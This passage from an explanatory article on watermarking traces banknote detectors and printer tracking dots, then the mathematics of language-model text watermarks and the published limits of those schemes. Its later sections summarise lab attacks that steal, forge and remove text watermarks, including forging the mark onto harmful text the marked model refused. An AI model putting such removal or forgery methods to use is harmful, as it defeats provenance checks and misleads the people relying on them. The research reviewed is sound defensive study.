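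He found that the code contained the letters "DMRC", the stock-market symbol of Digimarc, a US company that specialises in digital watermarks. Digimarc separately confirmed that it had written the code under contract to the banking group, according to MacTech's *Photoshop CS uses anti counterfeiting technology* (2004).

Murdoch and Laurie then followed the program's calculations step by step as it processed different images. They found that it divides an image into segments, sharpens them and measures how rapidly light and dark alternate. A later stage compares the results with fixed thresholds. They published these stages without a complete description of the signal in the banknotes. In July 2006 Murdoch wrote that the public still did not know how the system worked.

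People got round the Photoshop check without needing to understand how it worked. Wired reported that users began finding ways past it almost as soon as they heard about it, using ordinary software. Adobe's Kevin Connor conceded that it was "probably not bulletproof protection" and never would be, because a stricter check would disrupt customers' work. Murdoch thought that someone could probably alter a program to skip the detector. Hiding the detector's code doesn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't have to deceive the detector.

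The check also stopped people who had permission to use banknote images. A designer with written authorisation from the Bank of England could not open the images in Photoshop, according to The Register's *Adobe anti-counterfeiting code trips up kosher users* (2004).

Opinions of the system depended on what people expected it to do. The security expert Bruce Schneier told CBS News that it was a great system because it "stops the casual counterfeiter". Eugene Spafford, also a security expert, thought Adobe should have told its customers, and wondered how closely it had been able to examine code it had not written. Participants in the mailing-list discussion that Harkless joined argued that serious counterfeiters would simply use other software, so only legitimate users would suffer. The central banks were already extending the system to make this harder. According to a news agency report that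 Harkless summarised in March 2004, the system was in about 90% of printer drivers, and scanners would follow.

The central banks kept the system after it was exposed. When the Bank for International Settlements formally announced it in March 2004, the CBCDG had 27 members. The European Central Bank then pressed for EU rules that would require computer manufacturers and importers to include it, according to The Irish Times' *ECB wants rules to deter PC banknote forgery*. Princeton CITP had already criticised the proposal for covering any product that could move images into or out of a computer. Murdoch and Laurie pointed out that open-source programs can't contain a secret component because their code is published, and that anyone could delete a published one.

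The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the system as voluntary to adopt and as one layer of protection among several, alongside the features the public can check.

The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group now has 36 members (*About CBCDG*). Mitchell's *Digimarc CDS Contract Extended* reports that the group renewed its agreement with Digimarc two years early. The agreement now runs to the end of 2029, almost 26 years after Photoshop users exposed the system. Mitchell describes the system as centred on a digital watermark embedded in the notes' artwork, so the general type of mark is public, although the details are not. Adobe's help page *Photoshop and CDS* still says Photoshop will not open detailed images of banknotes.

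### Yellow tracking dots

Colour laser printers and copiers add the yellow dots to whatever they print. A forged banknote from such a machine therefore carries information about its source, while genuine notes have no dots. The dots are similar to an AI text watermark, which also marks everything that users produce.

*Tracking dots in printers* (2016), a history based on government documents, dates the tracking arrangement to the early 1990s. European central banks feared that cheap colour printing would spread counterfeiting, and the mostly Japanese manufacturers feared regulation. The manufacturers' trade association proposed a voluntary system, which seems to have begun in 1993. The manufacturers sent the association a list of codes each year. Police scanned a suspect note, used a program called BITMAP to identify the manufacturer, and then asked the manufacturer's contact person which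 machine had produced it. By 1998 authorities in 23 countries were receiving the program on floppy disks.

The public learned much more about the dots in late 2004, when a magazine article quoted Peter Crean of Xerox. In an excerpt published by IT World Canada, he compared the dots to a licence plate and described how to see them. People still did not know what information the dots held, and Xerox had indicated that only the US Secret Service could read the code.

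The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) announced in its October 2005 press release, *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print*, that its team had broken the code in the tracking dots printed by the Xerox DocuColor line. The team had no detector to query, so it asked supporters to send in test pages. It received several hundred sets from about 100 printer models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots*. The researchers also printed the same page repeatedly on one machine. Part of the pattern stayed the same from page to page, like a serial number, while other parts increased in steps, like a clock.

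EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* describes a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows that the printer repeats over the whole page. Each position represents a binary digit, depending on whether it has a dot. The top row and the left-hand column contain check digits, so a reader can find and correct a single misread dot. Each of the other 14 columns can hold a number, and some give the time, date and printer's serial number, with two digits per column.

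Reading the code required no key, because the serial number was in ordinary binary notation and the only secret was the layout of the grid. Once the EFF had published the layout, anyone with a magnifying glass and a blue light could read the code on a DocuColor page, and the group put a free decoding program online. Seth Schoen, the EFF technologist who led the work, told Tom's Hardware that the project had cost less than $1,000. Once the printouts arrived, five people broke the code in about a week. The manufacturers had kept it secret for about 12 years, but the EFF's estimate suggests that a small group with enough samples could have broken it at any time.

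The method worked less well on other brands. By 2007, the researchers had decoded part of the date and time in the Epson and Konica Minolta patterns but not the serial numbers, according to slides from a hacker conference, *Decoding Identifying Printer Information* (2007). HP's dots formed a regular grid that they could not interpret, and Canon's repeated but otherwise looked chaotic. The EFF had also mistaken one column of the Xerox pattern for a separator, but a later independent researcher found that it shows whether the machine printed or copied the page. ScienceBlogs' *New information about the yellow dots code* (2018) adds that this researcher decoded a pattern that HP, Kyocera, Lexmark and Ricoh used.

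The largest published examination came from the Dresden University of Technology. TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018) describes a sample of 1,286 prints from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers. Part of the sample came from a German research centre that had studied the dots in 2005. In *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents*, Richter, Escher and colleagues (2018) described the dots as a feature of nearly all modern colour laser printers and developed an algorithm that finds them in a scan automatically. Earlier researchers had found them by comparing images by eye.

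Accounts differ on how many new patterns the researchers found. The paper's abstract mentions one. The Register's *German researchers defeat printers' doc-tracking dots* (2018) lists four, with capacities of 48, 64, 69 and 98 bits, and calls them all previously undiscovered. But at least the 98-bit pattern was probably already known, because the Xerox grid that the EFF decoded in 2005 has 14 columns of seven bits, which is also 98. Sophos says the study covered four formats in total, which fits the abstract better.

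The Register also reported that printers by Brother, Samsung and Tektronix seemed to have no dots. This is weak evidence about those brands, because EFF's *List of printers which do or do not display tracking dots* includes two Brother models that print them, and warns that a printer without visible yellow dots may mark its pages in some other way.

Richter, Escher and colleagues released their software, *Deda*, as a free toolkit. According to its documentation, it can read the dots, decode some of the patterns and anonymise a page by adding dots that make the code meaningless. It can also print dots the user specifies or copy those of another printer. Someone who knows the layout can therefore forge the code as well as remove it, and could in principle make a page appear to come from a machine that never printed it. The toolkit may not recognise new patterns.

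The researchers could not find out who had ordered the marking. TU Dresden reported that most manufacturers declined to comment and that one referred the researchers to Germany's central bank and the CBCDG, neither of which could explain the marking. By then the US Secret Service had acknowledged the arrangement with manufacturers, and the EFF had obtained some of the correspondence about it.

Police forces kept using the dots after the EFF's announcement. According to *Tracking dots in printers*, Europol, the EU's police agency, was still decoding them for national forces in 2009 and training officers to do so. By 2007 it was handling more requests about other documents than about forged euros. Printers also kept producing the dots. For *The determination of identity and uniqueness of color laser printouts*, Salim and Abdalla (2019) collected 400 pages from 93 Ricoh machines in Egyptian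 printing offices between 2014 and 2018. They found that each machine left its own pattern on every page.

These patterns did not change with the day, month or year, so Salim and Abdalla concluded that they did not encode a date or time. This differs from the time-stamped code that ScienceBlogs attributed partly to Ricoh, perhaps because the company used different codes on different models. *Overview and State-of-the-Art in Printer Forensics*, a 2026 survey by Nachevski, Ramadhan and colleagues, still lists detecting embedded codes among the ways to identify a printer. But the newest printers may not use yellow dots. Some of the machines in Egypt were probably several years old, and the EFF has suggested that recent models may use other marks.

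### How much the marks lost through exposure

Researchers did their published work on these marks without relying on a leaked design. The copiers and the image software either accepted or rejected any image, so researchers could change the image and test it again. The printers' tracking dots had no public detector, but anyone could collect many marked pages and compare them. Researchers have since used both approaches on text watermarks, by querying open detectors and by studying the output of models such as Claude.

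The Counterfeit Deterrence System's yes-or-no answers were enough for Photoshop users to find ways past it within days. More than two years later, Murdoch, who had examined both its behaviour and its code, still could not say exactly what it detected. Keeping the scheme secret therefore gave little protection against removal.

Murdoch never managed to produce a false positive, an image that the software wrongly took for a banknote. He thought the software's designers had chosen to miss some real banknotes so that it would rarely block anything else. By contrast, anyone could reproduce the EURion circles or a DocuColor code from the published description. But Murdoch's failure is only modest evidence that the software resists forgery, because he did not say how hard he had tried, and counterfeiters have nothing to gain from making harmless pictures look like money.

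Exposure did not make any of the marks useless. After researchers or users had published enough to defeat each mark at least some of the time, central banks kept issuing notes with EURion, the CBCDG gained members and extended its contract, and police kept decoding the dots. The marks could survive because most people who print or scan a banknote have never heard of them or don't take the trouble to avoid them. The central banks also seem to have planned for exposure, since they expected the public to discover the software check and did not depend on it alone.

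Continued use is weaker evidence that the marks work. A central bank may keep a feature because it costs little or because removing it would mean redesigning the note. Route Fifty reported that the Federal Reserve budgeted $2.9 million for research on deterring counterfeiting in fiscal 2003, a small sum for the issuer of the dollar. Nobody has published a count of the people who gave up when a copier or program blocked their banknote, and the sterling counterfeiting figures do not isolate this effect.

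People also sometimes credit tracking dots with more than the evidence supports. TU Dresden and The Register both cite Reality Winner, a US intelligence contractor who leaked a classified report, as an example of the dots exposing a source. But according to Sophos, the affidavit in the case says an internal audit led to her identification, so the dots were at most one clue.

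## What the mathematics says about a watermark whose method is public

The EURion circles and the printers' yellow dots had no key, so anyone who knew the pattern could reproduce it. Designers of text watermarks publish the scheme and keep only the key secret. Mathematicians can therefore work out what an outsider who has read the scheme can and cannot do, as long as their assumptions hold.

### Three published schemes

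The three best-known schemes all use a pseudorandom function to compute numbers from the key and the last few tokens. The function always returns the same output for the same input, but nobody without the key can feasibly tell its outputs from truly random numbers. The schemes differ in how these numbers affect the next token. Suppose a model has written "The weather today was cold and" and gives "overcast" a probability of 70% and "grey" 30%.

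Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, described his scheme in 2022 in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. Other researchers call it Gumbel-max sampling. He gave the formula in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023). Each candidate token i has a probability pᵢ from the model and a number rᵢ between 0 and 1 from the pseudorandom function. The software picks the token with the largest value of

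rᵢ^(1/pᵢ)

If "overcast" gets the number 0.6 and "grey" gets 0.9, their values are 0.6^(1/0.7) = 0.48 and 0.9^(1/0.3) = 0.70, so "grey" wins. With 0.8 instead of 0.9, "grey" would narrowly lose, because an unlikely token needs a number close to 1 to win.

This rule preserves the model's probabilities. The token it picks is also the one with the smallest value of −ln(rᵢ)/pᵢ. If rᵢ is random, that value behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate pᵢ. Among several such events, each happens first with a probability proportional to its rate, so the rule picks "grey" 30% of the time.

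To test a text, the detector recomputes the number r for each token and adds up ln(1/(1 − r)). It needs neither the prompt nor the model's probabilities. In text without the watermark each term averages 1, so 200 tokens score about 200, with a standard deviation of 14. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues at Meta, 2026) gives the exact distribution of this score, so a provider can choose its false-positive rate in advance. The paper also restates a proof that watermarked text scores at least T + 0.645H on average, where T is the number of tokens and H is their total entropy, a measure of how much freedom the model had.

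With one unit of entropy per token, 200 watermarked tokens would have an average score of at least 329, nine standard deviations above ordinary text. With a tenth of a unit per token, the guaranteed average is only 213, less than one standard deviation above ordinary text. Aaronson told AXRP that the length needed for detection grows with the inverse square of the average entropy, so halving the entropy quadruples the length.

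In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) use the pseudorandom numbers at each step to put a fraction γ of all tokens on a green list and the rest on a red list. The software then adds a constant δ to the model's raw score for every green token. This multiplies each green token's probability by e^δ, and the software then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. With δ = 2, the multiplier is about 7.4, and if "grey" is green and "overcast" is red, the probability of "grey" rises from 30% to 76%. A token that was almost certain to be chosen remains so even when it is red.

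The detector rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. If G of the T tokens are green, its score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

This is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would produce.

SynthID-Text's knockout tournament starts with 2^m candidates and lasts m rounds. Each round has its own function, which gives every token a score of 0 or 1, and the software breaks ties at random. Dathathri and colleagues mostly used 30 rounds, which would take more than a billion candidates for every token. Software can avoid this by calculating the effect of each round on the probabilities. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, give the formula for one round:

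new p(x) = p(x) × (1 + g(x) − q)

Here g(x) is the token's score in that round, and q is the total probability of the tokens that score 1. If "grey" scores 1 and "overcast" scores 0, then q is 0.3 and the probability of "grey" becomes 0.3 × 1.7 = 0.51. The tournament gives the same answer, because "grey" loses only if both candidates in a pair are "overcast", which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

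The detector averages the scores over every token and every round. Ordinary text averages 0.5. For 200 tokens and 30 rounds, an average of 0.526 is four standard deviations above that.

The example also shows how the green list and the tournament affect the text differently. The table gives the probability of "grey" for each way the key can treat the two words, assuming each word has an even chance of being favoured.

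| Words that the key favours | Green list, δ = 2 | One tournament round |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 30% | 30% |
| Neither | 30% | 30% |
| Only "grey" | 76% | 51% |
| Only "overcast" | 5% | 9% |
| Average | 35% | 30% |

The green list makes "grey" more common on average than the model's own probabilities would, while the tournament does not. In principle, an outsider without the key could detect such a shift by comparing watermarked text with the same model's ordinary output.

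The three schemes also differ in what was secret from the start. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' basic version has no key, so anyone can rebuild the lists and run the detector. They offer a version with a key for providers that want to keep the lists private. Aaronson intended only OpenAI to have the key. SynthID-Text's algorithm and code are public, so the secrecy of a deployed watermark depends on its keys.

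### A 200-token example

Suppose a passage has 200 tokens and half the vocabulary is green at each step. Someone writing without the key would use about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. A passage with 130 green tokens has a z-score of 30/7.07 = 4.24, and the probability of a count that high by chance is about 1 in 90,000. With 115 green tokens, the z-score is 2.12 and the probability is about 1 in 60. These figures use the normal approximation, and the exact probabilities are slightly higher.

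Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of z = 4, which a 200-token passage reaches with 129 green tokens. About 30 in a million human-written passages of this length would reach it by chance. Lowering the threshold to 115 green tokens would raise that number to about 17,000.

A passage half as long with the same proportion of green tokens is much weaker evidence. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) calculate in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* that the probability of 65 green tokens out of 100 is roughly 1 in 1,000.

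Real watermarked passages can contain far more than 130 green tokens. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' test with a small open model, 200-token passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, and 98.4% passed the threshold. Most of the failures were low-entropy passages, such as near-copies of text the model had memorised. One sports report full of dates and times had a z-score of only 2.40.

The example also shows how much the key helps with removal. Suppose an editor wants to reduce the count from 130 to 115, and each token's list depends only on the token before it. Replacing one token then affects two positions, because it also changes the list for the next token. Without the key, each affected position has an even chance of being green after the replacement, compared with 65% before. The editor loses 0.3 green tokens per replacement on average and needs about 50 replacements, a quarter of the passage.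 With the key, a well-chosen replacement turns two green tokens red, so eight replacements are enough. These estimates ignore the need for the replacements to read well, which would make the task harder in both cases.

The advantage is smaller when every token is green at the start. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that if someone with full knowledge makes 200 ideal replacements in a passage of 1,000 green tokens, 600 green tokens remain and z is 6.3, still far above the threshold. After 200 uninformed replacements, about 800 green tokens would remain.

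### What the key gives its holder

Anyone with the key can calculate a text's score before publishing it and see whether it will pass. A forger can choose green tokens while writing. With half the vocabulary green, 16 green tokens in a row are enough to reach z = 4. Someone who wants to remove the watermark can change the tokens that contribute most to the score. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (He, Shang and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of editing to model a user who knows both the function and the key.

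On the podcast AXRP, Aaronson discussed publishing the key. Anyone could then check a text without using OpenAI's server, but they could also keep changing it until the detector no longer found the watermark. The host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that a rival company could watermark offensive text to make it look as though OpenAI's model had written it. Aaronson agreed that the key has to stay secret to guard against this.

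Someone who knows only the scheme has the function but not the key it takes as input. They could guess a key, rebuild the lists and score a long watermarked text, and the correct key would stand out with a very high score. But a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer testing a trillion a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. If the function is a good pseudorandom function, no feasible method is much better than guessing.

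This protects the key, but it does not fully hide which tokens the key makes more likely. The guarantee is that outsiders can't predict the function's output for a context they have not seen. When the same few words recur in many watermarked texts, outsiders can count which tokens follow them unusually often, a technique called watermark stealing that does not require the key.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimated the work needed to build a complete table of the lists. If the lists depend on the last h tokens and the vocabulary has V tokens, an attacker has to submit V^(1+h) tokens to the detector. For a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 2.5 billion tokens when h is 1 and about 3 × 10²³ when h is 4. But a forger does not need the complete table, because a few thousand common phrases may be enough, and laboratory attacks have exploited this. A larger h also makes the watermark more fragile, because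 changing one token alters the lists for the next h tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommended an h of 2 or 3 for their simple version, while Dathathri and colleagues used 4.

Even a forger who knows nothing about the scheme can take a genuine watermarked passage and change a few words that matter, such as a name or a "not". Feng and colleagues call this piggyback spoofing. A passage with 160 green tokens would still be well above the threshold after such a change. Any watermark that survives small edits allows this, since the detector cannot distinguish an innocent correction from a malicious change. Feng and colleagues therefore add a second watermark, with its own key, that breaks when someone edits the text.

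### Undetectability without the key

In *Undetectable watermarks for language models* (2024), Christ, Gunn and Zamir proved that a watermark can stay hidden from anyone who lacks the key. They consider a tester who has access to either the original model or the watermarked one and can send any number of prompts, choosing each one after reading the earlier answers. The watermark is undetectable if no efficient tester can identify the model noticeably more often than by guessing. The provider can still detect the watermark with the key.

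*Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) gives the formal version. No tester whose running time is polynomial in the security parameter λ (roughly the key length) may beat guessing by more than negl(λ), a function that eventually shrinks faster than 1/λ, 1/λ² or any other inverse power of λ.

According to the same paper, neither Aaronson's scheme nor the green list is undetectable in this sense. The green list shifts the average probabilities. Aaronson's scheme preserves them, but Sander and colleagues point out that its basic form gives the same answer every time someone repeats a prompt. In its usual configuration, SynthID-Text preserves the probability of any single response, averaged over all possible keys. This guarantee is also weaker than undetectability, because repeated responses to the same prompt are less varied than they would be without the watermark.

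Christ, Gunn and Zamir's construction encodes each token as a string of bits. The model's predictions give a probability p that the next bit is 1. The software takes a number u between 0 and 1, derived from the key, and writes a 1 if u is less than p. *MirrorMark* (Jiang, Kordi Boroujeny and colleagues, 2026) explains that the detector adds ln(1/u) to a score for every 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) for every 0. Each bit adds an average of 1 if the text is unrelated to the key. In watermarked text, the average is 1 plus the bit's entropy, or 1.69 when 0 and 1 are equally likely.

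The main difficulty is keeping the values of u from repeating. If every answer used the same u for its first bit, a tester could ask one question many times and notice that the first bit never changed. The software therefore chooses the opening of each answer truly at random. Once the opening contains enough entropy, it becomes the input to the pseudorandom function for the rest of the answer. Two answers almost never share such an opening, so outsiders have no repeated context to study. The detector tries each possible length of opening until one reveals the watermark.

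The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption, and cryptographers can build pseudorandom functions from one-way functions.

Undetectability protects a watermark at the first two steps of disclosure. People who have read the scheme and collected as many answers as they like still cannot confirm that the provider uses it. Nor can they steal the watermark by counting words, because any count that revealed a favoured token would also distinguish the watermarked model from the unwatermarked one. But the tester in the definition can query only the model, not the detector, so the theorem does not cover a watermark whose detector is open to outsiders. Undetectability also does not make the watermark robust. In the basic construction, changing the opening of a text destroys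 the input on which the rest of the watermark depends.

### Detection with a public key

In his April 2023 interview with AXRP, Aaronson described a more ambitious design, in which anyone could check for the watermark with a public key but only the holder of a private key could insert it. He did not know how to build it. By October, *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2023) had provided a construction.

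The scheme uses a digital signature, a string of bits that only the holder of a private key can produce for a given message but that anyone can verify with the matching public key. The model first writes an opening passage normally. The software signs this passage and hides the signature in the text that follows, one bit per block of tokens. For each block, it generates candidates until a public hash, a function that turns the block into a 0 or a 1, gives the bit it needs. This takes two attempts per block on average. A reader recomputes the hashes to recover the signature, then checks it against the opening passage with the public key.

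The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signature, that the hash behaves like a random function and that every block has enough entropy to produce either bit. Under these conditions, making the detector public does not help a forger sign a new passage. The watermarked text also follows the model's probabilities so closely that no efficient test, other than a check for the signature, can distinguish it from the model's ordinary output.

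The construction needs much more text than a statistical watermark. If ten tokens carry one bit, a 300-bit signature takes 3,000 tokens. The signature is also valid only for the exact passage that the provider signed. This prevents piggyback spoofing of that passage but makes the watermark easy to remove, since a small change can invalidate the signature. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) proposes signatures that remain valid after some changes. Any public detector still has the other problem that Aaronson described, that an editor can use it to find out when the watermark is gone.

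### Why no watermark survives every rewrite

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang and colleagues call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without reducing the quality of the text. They prove that strong watermarks, whether the scheme is public or secret, are impossible under two assumptions.

One assumption is that the attacker can tell whether a changed text still answers the prompt as well as before. The other is that the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and that enough of these changes can lead from any good answer to practically any other. For text, the attacker might use a second language model to replace a short passage at a time.

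The attacker repeatedly makes a random change to the text and keeps it only if the quality has not fallen. This is a random walk through the set of good answers. After enough steps, the text barely depends on the one the attacker started with, just as the order of a well-shuffled pack of cards barely depends on its original order. The final text is close to a random choice from all good answers to the prompt. The detector cannot flag most good answers, because it would then also flag those that people wrote. So it flags the attacker's text about as often as it raises a false alarm.

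The attacker does not use the key, the detector or the scheme, and does not need to know that the text has a watermark. Keeping the watermark completely secret therefore protects a provider from this attack no better than publishing everything except the key. The attack also requires less skill than producing the original text, because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one.

The theorem does not guarantee that removal takes few enough steps for a student to tolerate, and its assumptions may fail for some kinds of text. A poem in a strict metre, for example, may have few small changes that preserve its quality. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also point out that someone with an equally good unwatermarked model could generate the text with that model instead. Watermarks can still withstand a limited number of edits, as in the 1,000-token example. Feng and colleagues summarise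 the research as showing that reliability declines as the attacker is able to edit more.

Aaronson had conceded informally in 2022 that paraphrasing the text with another AI would defeat his watermark. He later gave AXRP the example of a student who asks for an essay in French and puts it through Google Translate.

### Hardness assumptions after autumn 2026

Undetectability and public-key detection both depend on some problems being too hard to solve in practice. In October 2026, AI systems refuted several long-standing assumptions about hard problems. The most prominent was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, takes exponential time in the number of variables. The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026) that OpenAI's AI had refuted it in work released on 26 October. The refutation came with a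 machine-checked proof, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and Anthropic published its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

The refutation doesn't break the watermark constructions, because their proofs require that no polynomial-time attack exists, and an algorithm can be faster than exponential time but still much slower than polynomial time. Whether 3-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm is the P versus NP question, which remains open. If 3-SAT had one, an attacker could reverse any one-way function, and both constructions would fail.

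The new 3-SAT algorithms also do not necessarily find a 128-bit key faster than guessing. To turn the search for a key into a 3-SAT problem, an attacker must add variables for every intermediate step of the pseudorandom function. The resulting problem has far more than 128 variables, so even a much faster 3-SAT algorithm may take longer than trying every key.

The other results of that month are even less relevant to watermarks. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, by Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), refutes two hypotheses about problems already solvable in polynomial time. It lowers the exponents in their running times only slightly, from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released on 6 October. That proof shows that certain approximation problems are hard, so it provides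 no attack.

Some newer watermarks rely on more specific assumptions. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* includes an undetectable scheme whose security depends on sparse LPN (learning parity with noise). Solving this problem means recovering a secret string of bits from many clues about whether the sum of a few of the bits is odd or even, when some of the clues are wrong. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not give a polynomial-time solution to this problem either. But sparse LPN resembles 3-SAT more closely than an ordinary cipher does, so faster algorithms for 3-SAT could reduce its safety margin and force designers to use larger parameters.

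### Where the proofs stop

All these proofs describe idealised schemes, and an implementation can differ from them in important ways. Feng and colleagues give the example of Bileve, another scheme that writes a signature into the text, where the signature can fail even if nobody has edited the text. A model may produce a word as two tokens, but the detector works only from the finished text and may treat the word as one token, so the signature no longer matches.

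The calculated false-positive rates assume that the tokens in an ordinary text are independent, but people repeat phrases. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that uses the full name 40 times gains 40 green tokens from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once. Fernandez and colleagues found that this may not be enough, because some phrases are common throughout a language and a particular key may happen to make them green. They tested 50 keys on unwatermarked text, chose the one whose error rates came closest to the calculated ones, and checked the result on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents. A provider that picks a random key and relies on the calculated rates could therefore accuse more human writers than it expects.

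The proofs do not help with short or predictable texts either, because they guarantee detection only when a text has enough entropy. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, so this problem may get worse as models improve.

The definitions can also omit what users normally do. In *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024) observe that people send several prompts, refine the answers and combine parts of them. Earlier definitions of robustness covered a single prompt and did not guarantee that the combined text would carry a watermark. More than a year after ChatGPT's release, the paper supplied a definition and a proof for this case.

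Every proof assumes that the provider chose the key at random and kept it secret. That assumption fails if a programmer leaves the key in published code, uses the example key from the documentation or generates the key from something predictable, such as the date. Text watermarked with a copied key passes the same test as genuine text, much as the notes Reis ordered in 1925 passed the Bank of Portugal's inspection.

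## Laboratory experiments on learning, forging and removing text watermarks

Researchers put a watermark into a model on their own computers, then attack it to measure how well watermark stealing can reveal which word choices the secret key makes more likely. They know which texts carry the mark, so they can count an attacker's successes exactly. Nobody outside the provider can do that for a watermark in public use.

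Most of the experiments attack versions of the green list, and several include SynthID-Text. The attacks' success rates can be compared only when the detectors are equally strict. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of ordinary texts, a forger with no skill will fool it about 5% of the time, but if it wrongly flags only 0.1%, the same forger will almost never succeed.

### Learning a watermark for $42

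In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) gave the first practical demonstration that an outsider can learn a watermark without the key. They marked Llama models of 7 and 13 billion parameters with SelfHash, a version of the green list that earlier researchers had considered safe from forgery. Their simulated attacker knew the scheme but not the key, could not use the detector and had no unmarked text from the same model. The attacker collected 30,000 answers, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices in January 2024, and used them to estimate which tokens the key favoured. Results hardly improved after the first 10,000 answers.

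A forgery counted as a success only if it fooled a detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate and GPT-4 rated its quality at 6.5 out of 10 or higher. When the attacker used another small model, Mistral 7B, to write the text, between 80% and 86% of the forgeries met both conditions. The forgeries averaged about 450 tokens.

The attacker could also put the mark on text that the marked model would have refused to write. The 13-billion-parameter Llama model refused every harmful request in the test, while Mistral refused only 4%. Although the attacker had learned the watermark from harmless news text, 87% of the forged answers to the harmful requests succeeded.

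The same estimates helped remove the watermark from texts of more than 1,000 tokens. On its own, DIPPER, a model trained to paraphrase, removed it from at most 3% of them. When the attacker used the estimates to steer DIPPER away from favoured tokens, it removed the watermark from 76% to 90%. The new versions kept the meaning but read less smoothly. In one test their perplexity, which measures how unlikely the words are according to another language model, rose from 3.9 to 7.0.

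### Forgery through a trained model

A model trained on watermarked text picks up some of the watermark's patterns, a side effect that researchers call radioactivity. In *DITTO*, An, Park and colleagues (2025) used this effect to forge watermarks. They trained a small model on 10,000 texts from a watermarked model, measured how its predictions changed, and amplified that change to steer a copy that had not been trained on those texts. The attacker does not need to know the watermarking scheme or the probabilities that the watermarked model assigns to tokens.

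They watermarked Llama models with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters using SynthID-Text, and imitated them with models of 3 billion and 1 billion parameters. On Dolly, a collection of questions and writing tasks, a detector set to a 0.1% false-positive rate accepted at least 80% of the forgeries and about 95% of the genuine watermarked text.

The same method failed on book reports. The detector accepted 8% of the larger imitator's forgeries, compared with 2% of its ordinary text. For the smaller imitator, the figures were 1% and 3%. An and colleagues had chosen Dolly for their main SynthID-Text test because it had given the most stable results against the green list, so the result of that test comes from favourable conditions.

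In the Dolly results, the detector accepted 10% of the smallest model's unmarked answers at a setting that should have accepted one in a thousand. The threshold was therefore much looser than stated, which probably inflated the forgers' results as well. For the green list, two tables in the paper give different figures, 85% and 64%, for what appears to be the same test.

An and colleagues report that strengthening the forgery did not consistently raise the text's perplexity. In the SynthID-Text test, forgeries imitating the larger model had almost the same perplexity as genuine marked text, while those imitating the smaller model had less than half as much. But perplexity does not measure accuracy. One sample forgery describes *Great Expectations* as the adaptation of a fairy tale, and another makes Ishmael the captain of the *Pequod*. A reader who knows the books would doubt that a leading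 model wrote these reports, even if the detector found its watermark.

### Adaptive stealing

An outsider may not know how many preceding tokens the software combines with the key, or which of them matter. Jovanović and colleagues' method uses a fixed guess. The method in *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps several guesses and chooses the most promising one for each new token.

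Their attacker had 10,000 marked texts from OPT-2.7B or Llama 3 8B, and no access to the detector or the scheme's settings. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector accepted 36% to 48% of the adaptive method's 200-token green-list forgeries, and 6% to 19% of those that a version of the older method produced from the same texts. The adaptive method needed about 2,000 texts to do as well as the older one did with 10,000.

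It had much less success with SynthID-Text, where the detector accepted 4% to 13% of its forgeries, compared with 2% to 4% of those made with the older method.

The results also depended heavily on the forger's own model. When that model divided text into the same tokens as the marked model, the detector accepted at least 90% of the green-list forgeries. An attacker has this advantage only if they can run a model that uses the provider's vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues also concede that their method causes relatively large damage to text quality.

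### Why the forgery rates disagree

In *MarkSec* (September 2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues compared attacks by the access they need. They tested two forgers on a green-list watermark in Llama 3.1 8B, with the detector set to a 1% false-positive rate.

One of them, DE-MARK, fooled the detector 98% to 100% of the time, but only 47% to 64% of its texts also passed an automatic quality check. It made about 20,000 queries and took more than 11 hours to produce 100 texts. It also used the marked model's scores for candidate tokens, which a chatbot's users normally cannot see. These scores may not be essential. An and colleagues tested a version of DE-MARK that works without them, and a stricter detector still accepted 70% to 90% of its forgeries.

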